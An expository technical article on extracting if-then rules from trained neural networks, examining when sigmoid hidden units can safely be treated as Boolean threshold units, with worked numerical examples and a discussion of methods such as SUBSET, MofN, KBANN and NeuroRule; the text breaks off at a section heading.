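# Treating sigmoid hidden units as Boolean threshold units when extracting rules from neural networks

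## What does it mean to read a sigmoid unit as true or false?

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into if-then rules that a person can read. A network stores what it has learned in hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them why it gave a particular answer. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives several reasons to extract rules. Doctors, for instance, may want to see how a diagnostic system reaches its conclusions before they trust it, and a network trained on scientific data may have picked up a pattern that the scientists had missed. The first extraction method appeared in 1988. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found that work surged in the 1990s, declined, and then revived in recent years as interpretability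 became a concern again.

A sigmoid unit can output any number between 0 and 1, but a condition in a rule is either true or false. Much of the early work therefore treated each unit as if it were always fully on or fully off. Whether this does any harm depends on the exact assumption, which researchers have tended to state loosely.

### Units, weights and net inputs

A unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more constant, the bias. The total is the unit's net input:

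net = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the incoming numbers, w₁ to wₙ the weights and b the bias. Some papers, including *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993), subtract the bias instead, which only flips its sign. Input units describe a case, such as a patient's symptoms, and output units give the answer. Hidden units, in one or more layers between them, combine the inputs into intermediate features.

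Each hidden or output unit turns its net input into an activation, the number it sends on, by means of a transfer function. Three of these matter here:

- the threshold function: 1 if net > 0, and 0 otherwise
- the logistic function: 1 / (1 + e^(−s·net))
- the hyperbolic tangent: (e^net − e^(−net)) / (e^net + e^(−net))

The term "sigmoid" covers both the logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent. The logistic function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 where the net input is zero. Its slope parameter s, normally 1, sets how steep the rise is, and as s grows the curve approaches the threshold function's step. The hyperbolic tangent is the same S-shaped curve stretched to run from −1 to 1. It also rises faster, so its value at a net input of 1 corresponds to the logistic function's value at 2.

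| Net input | Logistic, s = 1 | Logistic, s = 5 | Hyperbolic tangent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

People who extract rules would like to treat hidden units as thresholds after training, but the training itself needs a smooth transfer function such as the sigmoid. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) describes backpropagation, which calculates how the network's error would change with each weight and then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This calculation uses the derivative of the transfer function. A threshold function's derivative is zero everywhere except at the step, where it is infinite, so backpropagation can't use it to adjust the weights.

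Researchers extracting rules had some reason to hope that sigmoid hidden units could be read as true or false. Rumelhart and colleagues observed that hidden units tend to move towards the extremes during training, because larger net inputs push the sigmoid towards its limits, but also that they can learn graded values when a task requires them. A logistic unit cannot reach 0 or 1 without infinitely large weights, so Rumelhart and colleagues trained their output units towards 0.1 and 0.9.

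### From a unit to a rule, and from rules to a network

Craven works through a threshold unit with five true-or-false inputs, x₁ to x₅, whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and whose bias is −9. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false. The net input is then at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and the other two inputs cannot lower it, so the unit outputs 1 whatever they are. This gives the rule "if x₁ and x₂ and not x₅, then the output is 1." Without the condition on x₅, the rule would be false, because the net input could fall to −3. Two more rules give an output of 1, one for x₁ and x₂ and x₃, and the other for x₁ and x₃ and not x₅. Together, the three rules match the unit on every possible input.

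A decompositional method reads every hidden and output unit as true or false, then chains the results into rules from inputs to answers. Craven calls such methods "local". According to *NN2Rules* (2022), existing decompositional methods assume a network with a single hidden layer of sigmoid units. A pedagogical method ignores the inside of the network. It feeds in cases, records the answers and looks for rules that reproduce them. It doesn't need to determine whether a hidden unit is on, off or somewhere between, so the on/off reading is a problem only for decompositional methods.

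Extracted rules can be scored on fidelity, the share of inputs on which they agree with the network, or on accuracy, the share on which they are correct. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, points out that when the network gets a case wrong, its rules lose accuracy if they copy the mistake and fidelity if they correct it. Zhou argues that people should prefer accuracy if they simply want a good set of rules, and fidelity if they want to know how the network works.

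Towell and Shavlik measured both on two problems of recognising sites in DNA. On the training examples, the rules extracted by their MofN method matched the network's answer 93% of the time on one problem and 99% on the other. Where the network was wrong, agreement dropped to 31% and 10%. The rules therefore agreed closely with the network when it was right but mostly disagreed with it when it was wrong. This is good for a biologist, but less helpful for someone trying to find out what the network does.

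### The saturation assumption

Towell and Shavlik assume that the units of a trained network are "either maximally active (i.e., have activation near one) or inactive", where inactive means an activation near zero. Most other methods of the time rely on the same assumption. It lets us treat each hidden or output unit as a step function, or equally as a Boolean rule, and the task is then to find out when the rule is true.

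Later authors repeat the assumption in slightly different words. Craven assumes that a threshold function can approximate each unit, so that a single on/off variable describes it. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, assume "approximately Boolean activation behavior" and warn that small weights leave a unit on the nearly straight middle of its curve, where the assumption is doubtful. El Mekkaoui and colleagues write in their review that decompositional methods assume activations are discrete after training.

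None of these formulations specifies how close an activation must be to 0 or 1, but the logistic function lets us calculate the net input needed for any chosen distance. With s = 1, an activation is within 0.05 of a limit only if the net input is at least 2.94 in absolute value, because 1/(1 + e^(−net)) reaches 0.95 when e^net = 19, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. Coming within 0.01 requires a net input of at least 4.60 in absolute value. A net input of 1 gives an activation of 0.73, which is on the "true" side of the midpoint but far from 1.

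If we replace the threshold function in Craven's unit with a logistic function and keep the weights, the activation is often well below 1 when the unit is on. The fourth input has no effect, so there are sixteen settings to consider, and four of them switch the unit on. In three of those four, the net input is exactly 1 and the activation is 0.73. The net input reaches 5 and the activation 0.99 only when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all true and x₅ is false. The rules still correctly give which side of 0.5 the activation falls on, but when the unit is on, the next layer usually receives 0.73 instead of the 1 that a threshold unit would send.

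Towell and Shavlik did not consider the assumption much of a restriction, since one can always steepen the logistic function. With s = 5, a net input of 0.59 brings the output within 0.05 of 1, and they raised s to 5 or more in one step of their method. But steepening the function changes the network. The assumption fits the steepened network better than the original, and the two may give different answers.

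Ordinary training does not guarantee that hidden activations will be close to 0 or 1. Towell and Shavlik stopped training once every output was within 0.20 of its target, and for a target of 1, a net input of 1.39 is enough. This criterion applies only to the output units, so hidden units can take any activations that help the outputs reach their targets.

### Near the limits, or safe to replace?

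The assumption, as people usually state it, conflates two claims. The first is that the units' activations lie near 0 or 1. The second is that the network would still classify every case as before if threshold units replaced the sigmoid units. A decompositional method depends on the second claim, or something close to it, because its rules describe the threshold version of the network, but papers on these methods tend to assert the first. Two very small networks show that neither claim implies the other.

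Suppose a network has one true-or-false input x, one hidden unit and one output unit, both logistic with s = 1, and its answer is "yes" when the output exceeds 0.5. The hidden unit has a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.5, so its activation is 0.62 when x is true and 0.38 when x is false. The output unit has a weight of 4 and a bias of −2, so its net input is about 0.49 when x is true and −0.49 when x is false, which makes the answer "yes" and "no" respectively. Replacing the hidden unit with a threshold unit changes these net inputs to 2 and −2 but leaves the answers the same. The rule "if x, then yes" therefore matches the network's answer for both values of x, even though neither logistic unit is ever saturated.

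If the network has ten hidden units instead of one, each with a weight of 5.9 from x and a bias of −2.95, each has an activation of 0.95 when x is true and 0.05 when x is false. The output unit has a weight of 12 from each hidden unit and a bias of −117. When x is true, its net input is 10 × 12 × 0.95 − 117 = −3, which gives an activation of about 0.05 and the answer "no". When x is false, its net input is −111, so the answer is again "no". Every unit is within 0.05 of a limit on every possible input, so by that standard the network is saturated. But if the hidden units are replaced with threshold units, the output unit's net input when x is true becomes 10 × 12 − 117 = 3, and the answer changes to "yes". An extraction method would therefore produce the rule "if x, then yes" for a network whose answer is "no" on both inputs.

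In the second network, ten small shortfalls, each multiplied by a large weight, add up to enough to change the output unit's result. So whether a unit's activation can safely be replaced with true or false depends on the unit's outgoing weights as well as the activation itself.

If a network classifies an example as positive when its output exceeds 0.5, replacing the output unit's logistic function with a threshold doesn't change the classification, because the logistic function exceeds 0.5 exactly when its net input exceeds zero. But many networks have one output unit per class and choose the class whose unit is most active. Craven notes that treating output units as thresholds is often a poor assumption in these networks. For example, if two units have activations of 0.9 and 0.7, the network chooses the first unit's class, but two threshold units would both output 1, leaving the classes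 tied.

The two claims also need different evidence. Testing the first means running cases through the network and looking at the activations. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes an early attempt by Bochereau and Bourgine, who studied a network that chose the opening call in bridge. They sorted its hidden units into "hard" and "soft" by where the units' net inputs mostly fell, and read only the hard ones as two-valued. One of the soft units tracked the number of points in the hand, a quantity unlikely to be captured by just two values.

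Testing the second claim requires replacing the sigmoid units with threshold units and comparing the answers. The fidelity of the finished rules is a rougher guide, because extraction usually involves other approximations. Towell and Shavlik attribute most of the disagreement between rules and network to the combined effect of many small weights that the rules leave out. A fidelity of 93% therefore does not show how much of the 7% disagreement, if any, comes from treating the units as Boolean. High accuracy is even weaker evidence, because the rules may be right where the network is wrong.

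Either claim may be about the training examples or about every input the network could receive, and it can hold for the training examples but fail for other inputs. If a training set contained only those settings of Craven's unit whose net inputs have a magnitude of 3 or more, the logistic version of the unit would look saturated on all of them. Its activation would still be 0.73 or 0.27 on the four missing settings.

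A rule such as "If x₁ and x₂ and not x₅, then yes" applies to every input that meets its conditions, including inputs nobody has tried, but Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on training examples. One of their two problems had 106 examples, each a sequence of 57 DNA letters, out of about 2 × 10³⁴ possible sequences. Perfect agreement on all of these may be unnecessary, since most will never turn up in a laboratory, but guaranteeing it requires an argument from the weights. Thrun gives such an argument in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. His method calculates the range of activations each unit can take over a whole region of inputs, and accepts a rule only if no input in the region could break it. This proof does not require the hidden units to be near 0 or 1.

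## Why did unit-by-unit rule extraction need the assumption?

Thrun's method checks each rule against the whole network. Most methods of the early 1990s instead wrote rules for one unit at a time, so they had to describe each unit's inputs and output by conditions that are either true or false. The saturation assumption makes that possible. It reduces the analysis of a single unit to adding up weights, and it allows the rules for one layer to be substituted into the rules for the next.

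### Adding up weights

A link with weight w from a unit with activation a contributes w × a to the net input of the unit it leads to. If a can be any number between 0 and 1, the link can contribute any fraction of its weight, and the possible net inputs form a continuous range. If a is always 0 or 1, the link contributes its whole weight or nothing. Towell and Shavlik use this to simplify the net input to

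net = (sum of the weights on the active links) + b

The unit's output now depends only on which of its incoming links are active. A unit with n incoming links has at most 2ⁿ combinations of active links, so a finite table could in principle describe everything it does. Rules are a shorter way to do this. Each rule consists of a few conditions that guarantee a positive net input, whatever the other links carry.

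To check the guarantee, we assume the worst case, in which every positive link the rule leaves out is inactive and every negative one is active. Craven's five-input unit has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, so a rule with no conditions has a worst-case net input of −9 − 4 = −13. Each condition raises this by the size of its weight. Requiring x₁ to be true adds 6, and requiring x₂ to be true adds 4, as does requiring x₃ to be true. Requiring x₅ to be false also adds 4, because it rules out the −4. A condition on x₄ adds nothing because its weight is 0.

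A rule is therefore valid exactly when its conditions add up to more than 13. No pair adds up to more than 10, and x₂, x₃ and "not x₅" add up to only 12. But x₁ with any two of those three adds up to 14, which gives the same three rules as before. All four conditions add up to 18, but the shorter rules already cover that case. The three rules can be combined using an m-of-n rule, which holds when at least m of n listed conditions are true. The output is 1 if x₁ is true and at least 2 of {x₂, x₃, not x₅} are true.

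### What the sign of a weight settles

This calculation did not include "not x₂" or plain "x₅" as a condition. In general, each input can appear in a rule in its plain form, in its negated form or not at all, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ candidate rules. But a logistic unit's activation is never negative, so a link with a positive weight can only raise the net input. Requiring x₂ to be false can't help guarantee that the unit is on, and neither can requiring x₅ to be true. Each input has only one useful form, which a rule either includes or leaves out, so 2ⁿ candidates remain. That is 32 instead of 243 for the five-input unit, and about a million instead of about 3.5 billion for a unit with 20 inputs.

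The sign argument works without saturation, since raising an activation pushes the net input in the same direction whether the unit ends up at 0.6 or at 1. But it applies only to a single unit. In a network with hidden units, an input may raise one hidden unit and lower another, so its effect on the answer may depend on the other inputs. For example, if the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is true, one rule needs x₁ and the other needs "not x₁". Craven therefore counts 3ⁿ candidates for methods that relate inputs directly to outputs.

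Researchers had a strong computational reason to extract rules one unit at a time, but doing so required them to treat the hidden units as either true or false.

### The search in practice

Towell and Shavlik call this kind of search the SUBSET method. The simplest version tries every single link, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on. Whenever a set guarantees a positive net input, it becomes a rule, and at the end the algorithm deletes any rule that a more general one already covers. Their own implementation handles positive and negative weights separately. For each hidden and output unit, it does the following:

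1. It looks for sets of positive links whose weights are together large enough to overcome the bias.
2. For each of these sets, it looks for the smallest sets of negative links that could switch the unit off again.
3. It writes a rule under which the unit is on if everything in the positive set is true and no blocking set is entirely true.

The five-input unit has only one negative link, so the second step comes down to asking whether x₅ can switch the unit off.

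| Positive links that are active | Net input, x₅ false | Net input, x₅ true | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂, x₃ | −1 | −5 | none |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | −3 | x₁ and x₂ and not x₅ |
| x₁, x₃ | 1 | −3 | x₁ and x₃ and not x₅ |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 5 | 1 | x₁ and x₂ and x₃ |

Every additional link doubles the number of sets. Sethi and Yoo (1994) reduced the search by considering the links in order of weight. Craven explains that once x₁ has failed as a rule on its own, no other single condition needs to be tried, because none has a larger weight. Even so, the bound that Sethi and Yoo derived for their search grows exponentially, roughly as 2ⁿ/√n. Other researchers limited the number of conditions in a rule. Towell and Shavlik instead limited the number of rules per unit, but SUBSET still produced about 300 rules for each of their two DNA problems.

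Towell and Shavlik's preferred method, MofN, avoids most of this search by grouping a unit's links by similar weight and treating the links in each group as interchangeable. It then discards groups that cannot affect whether the unit is on. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), they give the example of a unit with three links of weight about 6.1, four links of weight about 1.1 and a bias of −10.9. One strong link and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, too little to overcome the bias, while two strong links add up to 12.2, which is enough. The weak links therefore never matter, and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs".

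This shortcut relies heavily on the saturation assumption. MofN can drop the weak links only because the strong ones must contribute exactly 0, 6.1, 12.2 or 18.3, and the weak ones together are too small to raise a total of 6.1 to the threshold of 10.9. With graded activations, the strong links can also contribute amounts in between. If one strong link comes from a unit at 1 and another from a unit at 0.5, they contribute 9.15 together. The receiving unit is then off if one weak link is active and on if two are, so the links that MofN dropped decide the outcome.

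### Joining the rules of successive layers

The assumption so far concerns the inputs to a unit, and for the first hidden layer it is often exactly true. In Towell and Shavlik's problems, every input unit is 0 or 1 by construction, so the simplified net input is exact for that layer. The approximation starts where hidden units feed other units, so a network with no hidden units would need the assumption only for reading its output.

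Unit-by-unit methods join the rules of different units by name. Craven illustrates this with a network that has five inputs, three hidden units and one output, y:

- y if h₁ or h₂ or h₃
- h₁ if x₁ and x₂
- h₂ if x₂ and x₃ and x₄
- h₃ if x₅

Substituting the last three rules into the first eliminates the hidden units and defines y in terms of the inputs: y is true if x₁ and x₂ are true, or if x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true, or if x₅ is true.

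The substitution is valid only if "h₁" means the same thing in both rules. As the conclusion of one rule, it means that the net input of h₁ is above zero, so its activation is above 0.5. As a condition in the rule for y, it means that h₁ passes on its full weight, so its activation is 1. The two meanings are equivalent for a threshold unit, but we need the saturation assumption to ignore the difference for a sigmoid unit, because its activation can be 0.6, which satisfies the first meaning but is far from satisfying the second.

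To see what can go wrong, put the five-input unit in the second layer, so that its inputs are hidden units h₁ to h₅ with the same weights as before. Suppose h₁, h₂ and h₃ each have a net input of about 0.41, which gives an activation of 0.6, and h₅ is at 0. The rules for h₁, h₂ and h₃ correctly describe all three as on. The conditions of all three rules for the second-layer unit therefore hold, and each rule implies that this unit is on too. But its actual net input is

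0.6 × (6 + 4 + 4) − 9 = −0.6

The unit is off, with an activation of 0.35. If the hidden units had been threshold units, its net input would have been 5. This case is about as favourable as possible for switching the unit on, because h₁, h₂ and h₃ are all on and h₅ contributes nothing. So if no active hidden unit ever exceeded an activation of 0.6, the second-layer unit would never switch on, and its three rules would be wrong every time they applied.

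No single unit's rules are at fault here. The error comes from joining them.

### Who relied on it, and who did not

Craven credits Fu, Gallant, and Sethi and Yoo with developing unit-by-unit searches for rules whose conditions must all be true, and says that unit-by-unit methods for sigmoid networks, as a class, use the threshold approximation. *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) presented an algorithm called KT and tried it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. According to Craven, Fu limited the search depth and used steep sigmoids, which make the units behave more like threshold units.

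KT also finds disconfirming rules, which state when a conclusion is false. For the five-input unit, "if not x₁, then the output is 0" is a valid rule, because without x₁ the net input is at most 4 + 4 − 9 = −1. When a rule like this describes a hidden unit, the activation passed to the next layer must be close to 0. An activation of 0.4 would cause the same kind of problem as 0.6 does for a confirming rule.

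Alexander and Mozer avoided the search through sets of links. They compared a unit's weights with templates, idealised sets of weights that each correspond to one m-of-n rule, and chose the nearest. A unit with ten inputs could in principle express 393,660 such rules, but if true and false are coded as 1 and −1, the method needs to check at most 30 templates. It is fast because it chooses a template from the weights alone, without running examples through the network, but this also means that the matching step does not use the hidden units' actual activations.

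Besides the unit-by-unit search, Craven describes a second method by Gallant (1993), which passes ranges of possible activations through the whole network and accepts a rule only if the output is certain. Thrun later strengthened this method, which does not require saturated units.

Saito and Nakano (1988) tested each candidate rule on the complete network, so theirs is a pedagogical method, which never examines the hidden units. In Craven's account, they first set the inputs that the rule requires to be true to 1 and all the others to 0, and ran the network. They then also set the inputs that the rule requires to be false to 1 and ran it again. They accepted the rule if the network predicted the class in the first run but not in the second. Towell and Shavlik describe SUBSET as fundamentally similar to Saito and Nakano's approach, but the similarity is in the search through combinations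 of conditions.

The test's two runs also cannot show that a rule holds for every input it covers. Suppose the correct rule is "x₁ and not x₂ and not x₃ and not x₄", but the search allows only two negated conditions. The test may then accept "x₁ and not x₂ and not x₃", because x₄ is 0 in both runs and neither run covers the case where x₄ is 1 and the rule fails.

The method also loses the reduction in candidate rules that the sign argument provides. With 20 inputs and at most four conditions per rule, there are 87,441 candidates if each condition may be plain or negated, but only 6,196 if the signs of the weights determine which form to use. Without names for the hidden units, every rule must express an output directly in terms of the inputs. Towell and Shavlik report that Saito and Nakano, who allowed at most four conditions, still obtained more than 400 rules for one output unit out of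 23.

Towell and Shavlik wrote that most extraction methods rest on the saturation assumption, but they named two exceptions. Bochereau and Bourgine (1990) treated only some of their bridge network's hidden units as two-valued, and most methods for extracting fuzzy rules, such as Berenji's (1991), also avoid the assumption. A condition in a fuzzy rule can be true to a degree, so an activation of 0.6 need not be rounded to "true", but the reader then has to make sense of rules whose conditions are partly satisfied.

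### Networks built from rules

Towell and Shavlik had a better reason than most to expect on/off units, because their system, KBANN, builds its initial network to encode rules that experts have written. These rules may be incomplete or partly wrong, so backpropagation corrects the network with training examples, and MofN then turns the trained network back into rules. Each intermediate conclusion in the experts' rules gets its own hidden unit, so these units have names and meanings before training begins.

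*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) gives the initial weights that KBANN uses. A condition that must be true gets a weight of 4 and a condition that must be false gets −4. Towell and Shavlik chose this size because it worked well in practice. For a rule whose conditions must all hold, the bias is −4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of conditions that must be true. For a conclusion that any one of several conditions can establish, the bias is −2. In case the rules have missed something, KBANN also adds links they do not mention, with weights close to zero.

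The rule "A if B and C and D and not E", for example, becomes a unit with weights 4, 4, 4 and −4 and a bias of −10. If the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the net input is 12 − 10 = 2 when all the rule's conditions hold and −2 when one fails. Zero lies halfway between these values, so the new unit behaves like a threshold unit. Logicians had long known how to encode rules in threshold units, and Towell and Shavlik credit the idea to McCulloch and Pitts and to Kleene. Their own contribution was to train the resulting network.

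However, a net input of 2 gives an activation of 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. These values are clearly on and clearly off, but neither is within 0.05 of a limit. The difference can matter even before training. Suppose a rule has five conditions that must all be true, and each is an intermediate conclusion with an activation of 0.88 and a weight of 4. The rule's unit has a bias of −18, so its net input is 5 × 4 × 0.88 − 18, or about −0.4. The unit stays off although all five conditions hold. If the rule had only four conditions, the net input would be about 0.1 and the unit would be barely on. Larger initial weights would remove the problem by bringing the activations closer to 0 and 1. KBANN's construction therefore makes the assumption plausible but does not guarantee it.

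Training could then move the units in either direction. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik state that examining trained KBANN networks "validates both of these assumptions", namely that units stay close to 0 or 1 and keep their original meanings. They give no distribution of activations and no criterion for "close", so readers cannot tell how many units they examined or how many exceptions they would have tolerated. Their method also retrains the biases to make the network fit the Boolean reading better, which suggests that the fit was imperfect before.

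*Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell, Craven and Shavlik, 1991), a companion paper, gives more detail about where the assumption held. Its task was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous stretches out of a gene's message. The experts' rules lacked some intermediate concepts that the task required, so the researchers added hidden units that did not correspond to any rule. Each added unit took a stretch of 20 DNA letters as input and began with random weights near zero, so its initial activation was near 0.5.

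After training, the units built from rules "almost always" had activations near 0 or 1, but the added units were less likely to. Towell and colleagues occasionally had to make the added units' sigmoids progressively steeper during training to push their activations toward 0 or 1. Both kinds of unit were in the same network and learned from the same examples, so the starting weights are a likely cause of the difference, although the added units also had different connections and a different role.

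That is a bad sign for networks in which every hidden unit starts from random weights. Towell and Shavlik warned in 1991 that MofN was limited to KBANN networks because "randomly-configured networks violate its assumptions," but they did not specify which assumptions they meant. The assumption that hidden units keep their meanings during training cannot apply to units that had no meaning to begin with. The warning may concern only that assumption, so it does not establish that such units also fail to saturate.

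## When does replacing a sigmoid by a threshold give the wrong rule?

A graded hidden activation makes a rule wrong only if it changes whether a later unit turns on. That depends on the hidden activations, the weights on their outgoing links, and how far the later unit's net input is from zero.

### The margin condition

Take a later unit that receives activations h₁ to hₙ from hidden units, over links with weights v₁ to vₙ, and has a bias c. Its net input is

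net = v₁h₁ + … + vₙhₙ + c

A decompositional method replaces each activation hⱼ with its on/off reading bⱼ, which is 1 if hⱼ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This moves the later unit's net input by

shift = v₁(b₁ − h₁) + … + vₙ(bₙ − hₙ)

The later unit's own on/off reading changes only if the shift carries its net input across zero. The distance from the net input to zero is the unit's margin, and a shift smaller than the margin can't cross it. In the worst case all the terms of the shift point the same way and their sizes add up, so the replacement is safe for a given input whenever

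|v₁||b₁ − h₁| + … + |vₙ||bₙ − hₙ| < |net|

If a hidden unit's net input has size k, its activation differs from its on/off value by 1/(1 + eᵏ), which is never more than 0.5. Over a link with a weight of 4, this difference changes the later unit's net input by 1.51 when k is 0.5, by 0.48 when k is 2 and by 0.03 when k is 5.

The ten-unit network described earlier fails this condition when x is true, because the shift is 6 and the margin is only 3.

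The threshold can still give the right rule when the condition fails, because the shift may move the net input away from zero. In the network with a single hidden unit, the shift when x is true is 1.51, which exceeds the margin of 0.49. But the net input is already positive and the shift raises it, so the answer stays the same.

We can also use the margin of the threshold version of the network instead, which is often easier to find. For KBANN's rules whose conditions must all hold, that margin is 2. When the conditions have activations of 0.88 instead of 1, four of them lower the net input by 1.9, which is within the margin, but five lower it by 2.4, so only the rule with four conditions still worked.

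### Errors of commission and omission

Towell and Shavlik distinguish two kinds of disagreement between rules and a network. In an error of commission, a rule applies and implies that a unit is on, but the unit is off in the network. In an error of omission, the unit is on in the network, but no rule applies.

Treating an active hidden unit as 1 overstates its activation, and treating an inactive one as 0 understates it. Overstating an activation that has a positive weight, or understating one that has a negative weight, raises the later unit's net input and can cause an error of commission. The other two combinations lower the net input and can cause an error of omission.

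The KBANN rule with five conditions was an error of commission. The opposite error can occur in KBANN's units for conclusions that any one of several conditions can establish. Such a unit has a bias of −2 and a weight of 4 from each condition. If there are five conditions and all are false, with activations of 0.12, the net input is 5 × 4 × 0.12 − 2 = 0.4. The unit is on, but the rules don't derive its conclusion because none of its conditions holds.

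An error of commission puts at least one false rule on the list. After an error of omission, every rule may still be true, and the reader goes wrong only by assuming that the unit is off whenever no rule applies. Logicians call a method sound if it never makes errors of commission and complete if it never makes errors of omission. In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) prove that their method is both sound and complete for a class of networks they call regular. For other networks, they extract rules from regular parts and combine them so that the result is still sound.

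The on/off reading can cause both kinds of error even if the rules take every link into account.

### A worked example with four inputs

Suppose a network has four true-or-false inputs, two hidden units and one output unit:

- h₁ = logistic(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)
- h₂ = logistic(x₃ + x₄ − 1.5)
- the output is on if 4h₁ + 4h₂ > 3.5

Each hidden unit responds to one pair of inputs, and its activation is 0.18 if neither input is true, 0.38 if one is, and 0.62 if both are. The order of the pairs doesn't affect the output, so six cases cover all 16 input combinations.

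| True inputs in the two pairs | Number of inputs | 4h₁ + 4h₂ | Network | 4b₁ + 4b₂ | Boolean reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1.46 | off | 0 | off |
| 0 and 1 | 4 | 2.24 | off | 0 | off |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 3.02 | off | 0 | off |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 3.22 | off | 4 | **on** |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4.00 | on | 4 | on |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 4.98 | on | 8 | on |

The network's output is on exactly when at least 3 of the 4 inputs are true. Treating the hidden units as Boolean gives a different rule, "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)". Each hidden unit's activation exceeds 0.5 only when both its inputs are true, and if activations are rounded to 0 or 1, one active hidden unit is enough to switch the output on.

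This rule is wrong on two of the 16 inputs, 1100 and 0011, where the digits are the values of x₁ to x₄ in order. For 1100, changing h₁ from 0.62 to 1 raises the output unit's net input by 1.51, and changing h₂ from 0.18 to 0 lowers it by 0.73. The net input rises from −0.28 to 0.50, so the rule wrongly classifies the input as positive, an error of commission.

On input 1110, the rule is right only because two discrepancies cancel. The threshold reading overstates h₁ by 0.38 and understates h₂ by 0.38, so the net input stays at 0.50. The margin condition is cautious because it does not account for discrepancies cancelling or for their direction. It guarantees the correct answer only for 0000, although the rule is right on 14 inputs.

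If all inputs are equally common, the rule's fidelity is 87.5%. If 1100 and 0011 never occur in the training examples, its measured fidelity is 100%, which does not reveal the error.

Checking how well the weights match a rule doesn't reveal the problem either. In Alexander and Mozer's templates for inputs of 0 and 1, the rule "x₁ and x₂" has two weights of p and a bias of −1.5p, where p can be any positive number. The first hidden unit matches this template exactly with p = 1, so the extraction error, their measure of the mismatch between weights and template, is zero. Alexander and Mozer also recommend looking at p, because a small value suggests that the unit's activations are graded. They give 5 as an example of a large value, so p = 1 would raise doubts about the unit.

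Reading the hidden units as on or off loses the information needed to find the correct rule, even though the rule is simple. "At least 3 of {x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄}" is a single m-of-n rule, and one threshold unit connected directly to the inputs could compute it. A pedagogical method that tried all 16 inputs would have the information to find it.

### Which errors can a new bias repair?

Retraining the biases, as MofN does after simplifying a network, can't correct the rule in this example. The inputs 1100 and 1110 both turn the first hidden unit on and the second off, so any rule based only on these two on/off states gives the same answer for both inputs, whatever the output unit's weights and bias. But the network's output is off for 1100 and on for 1110.

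We can find the best possible fidelity by grouping the inputs by their on/off pattern and choosing the more common answer in each group:

| First and second hidden unit | Inputs | Network on | Network off | Unavoidable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| on, off | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| off, on | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| on, on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The extracted rule makes two errors, which is the minimum. A stricter output bias that required both hidden units to be on would remove these two errors of commission but introduce four errors of omission, on the inputs with exactly three true values.

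Changing the hidden units' biases does not help either. The second hidden unit must distinguish zero true inputs from one to separate 1100 from 1110, and one true input from two to separate 1010 from 1011. A single threshold can make only one of these distinctions.

In the ten-unit network, by contrast, the hidden units are all on when x is true and all off when x is false, so no information about x is lost. The threshold version outputs "yes" when x is true only because its output bias of −117 is not negative enough to offset hidden activations of exactly 1. With a bias of −123, its net input would be 120 − 123 = −3, and it would output "no" for both values of x, as the original network does.

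### Using three levels instead of two

In the four-input network, three levels are enough for each hidden unit: low, middle and high. The output is on if one hidden unit is high and the other is at least middle. "High" means that both inputs in a pair are true, and "at least middle" means that at least one is. Substituting these meanings gives the rule "at least 3 of the 4 inputs are true", which is correct for every input.

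The levels can differ slightly from the activations. The smallest margin in the original network is 0.28 and the two outgoing weights add up to 8, so by the margin condition each level may be off by up to about 0.035. Rounded values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are within this limit and give the right answer for all 16 inputs.

In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) describe a network in which a middle level matters in a similar way. They trained it to sort 1,000 artificial records of people into two groups by age and salary. They then removed all but 17 of its 386 links, which left three hidden units and 96.3% accuracy on the training records. The hidden units used the hyperbolic tangent, so their activations ranged from −1 to 1. Lu and colleagues grouped each unit's activations into a few levels and confirmed that the network remained accurate when those levels replaced the original values.

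The third hidden unit needed three levels: −1, 0.24 and 1. The table shows the activation of the output unit for the first group when the first hidden unit is at −1.

| Third hidden unit | Second hidden unit at 0 | Second hidden unit at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The middle level of the third unit, 0.24, leads to the same group as the low level when the second unit is at 0, and to the same group as the high level when the second unit is at 1. A single threshold on the third unit would have to put 0.24 with either the low level or the high level, and so would get one of the two columns wrong.

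Lu and colleagues tabulated every combination of levels, some of which may never occur in the records, so we cannot tell from the table how many people a two-level reading would misclassify. But one of their four rules for the first group comes from the middle level and would disappear if that level counted as high. This rule covers people under 40 who earn between 50,000 and 100,000.

### Making the hidden units steeper

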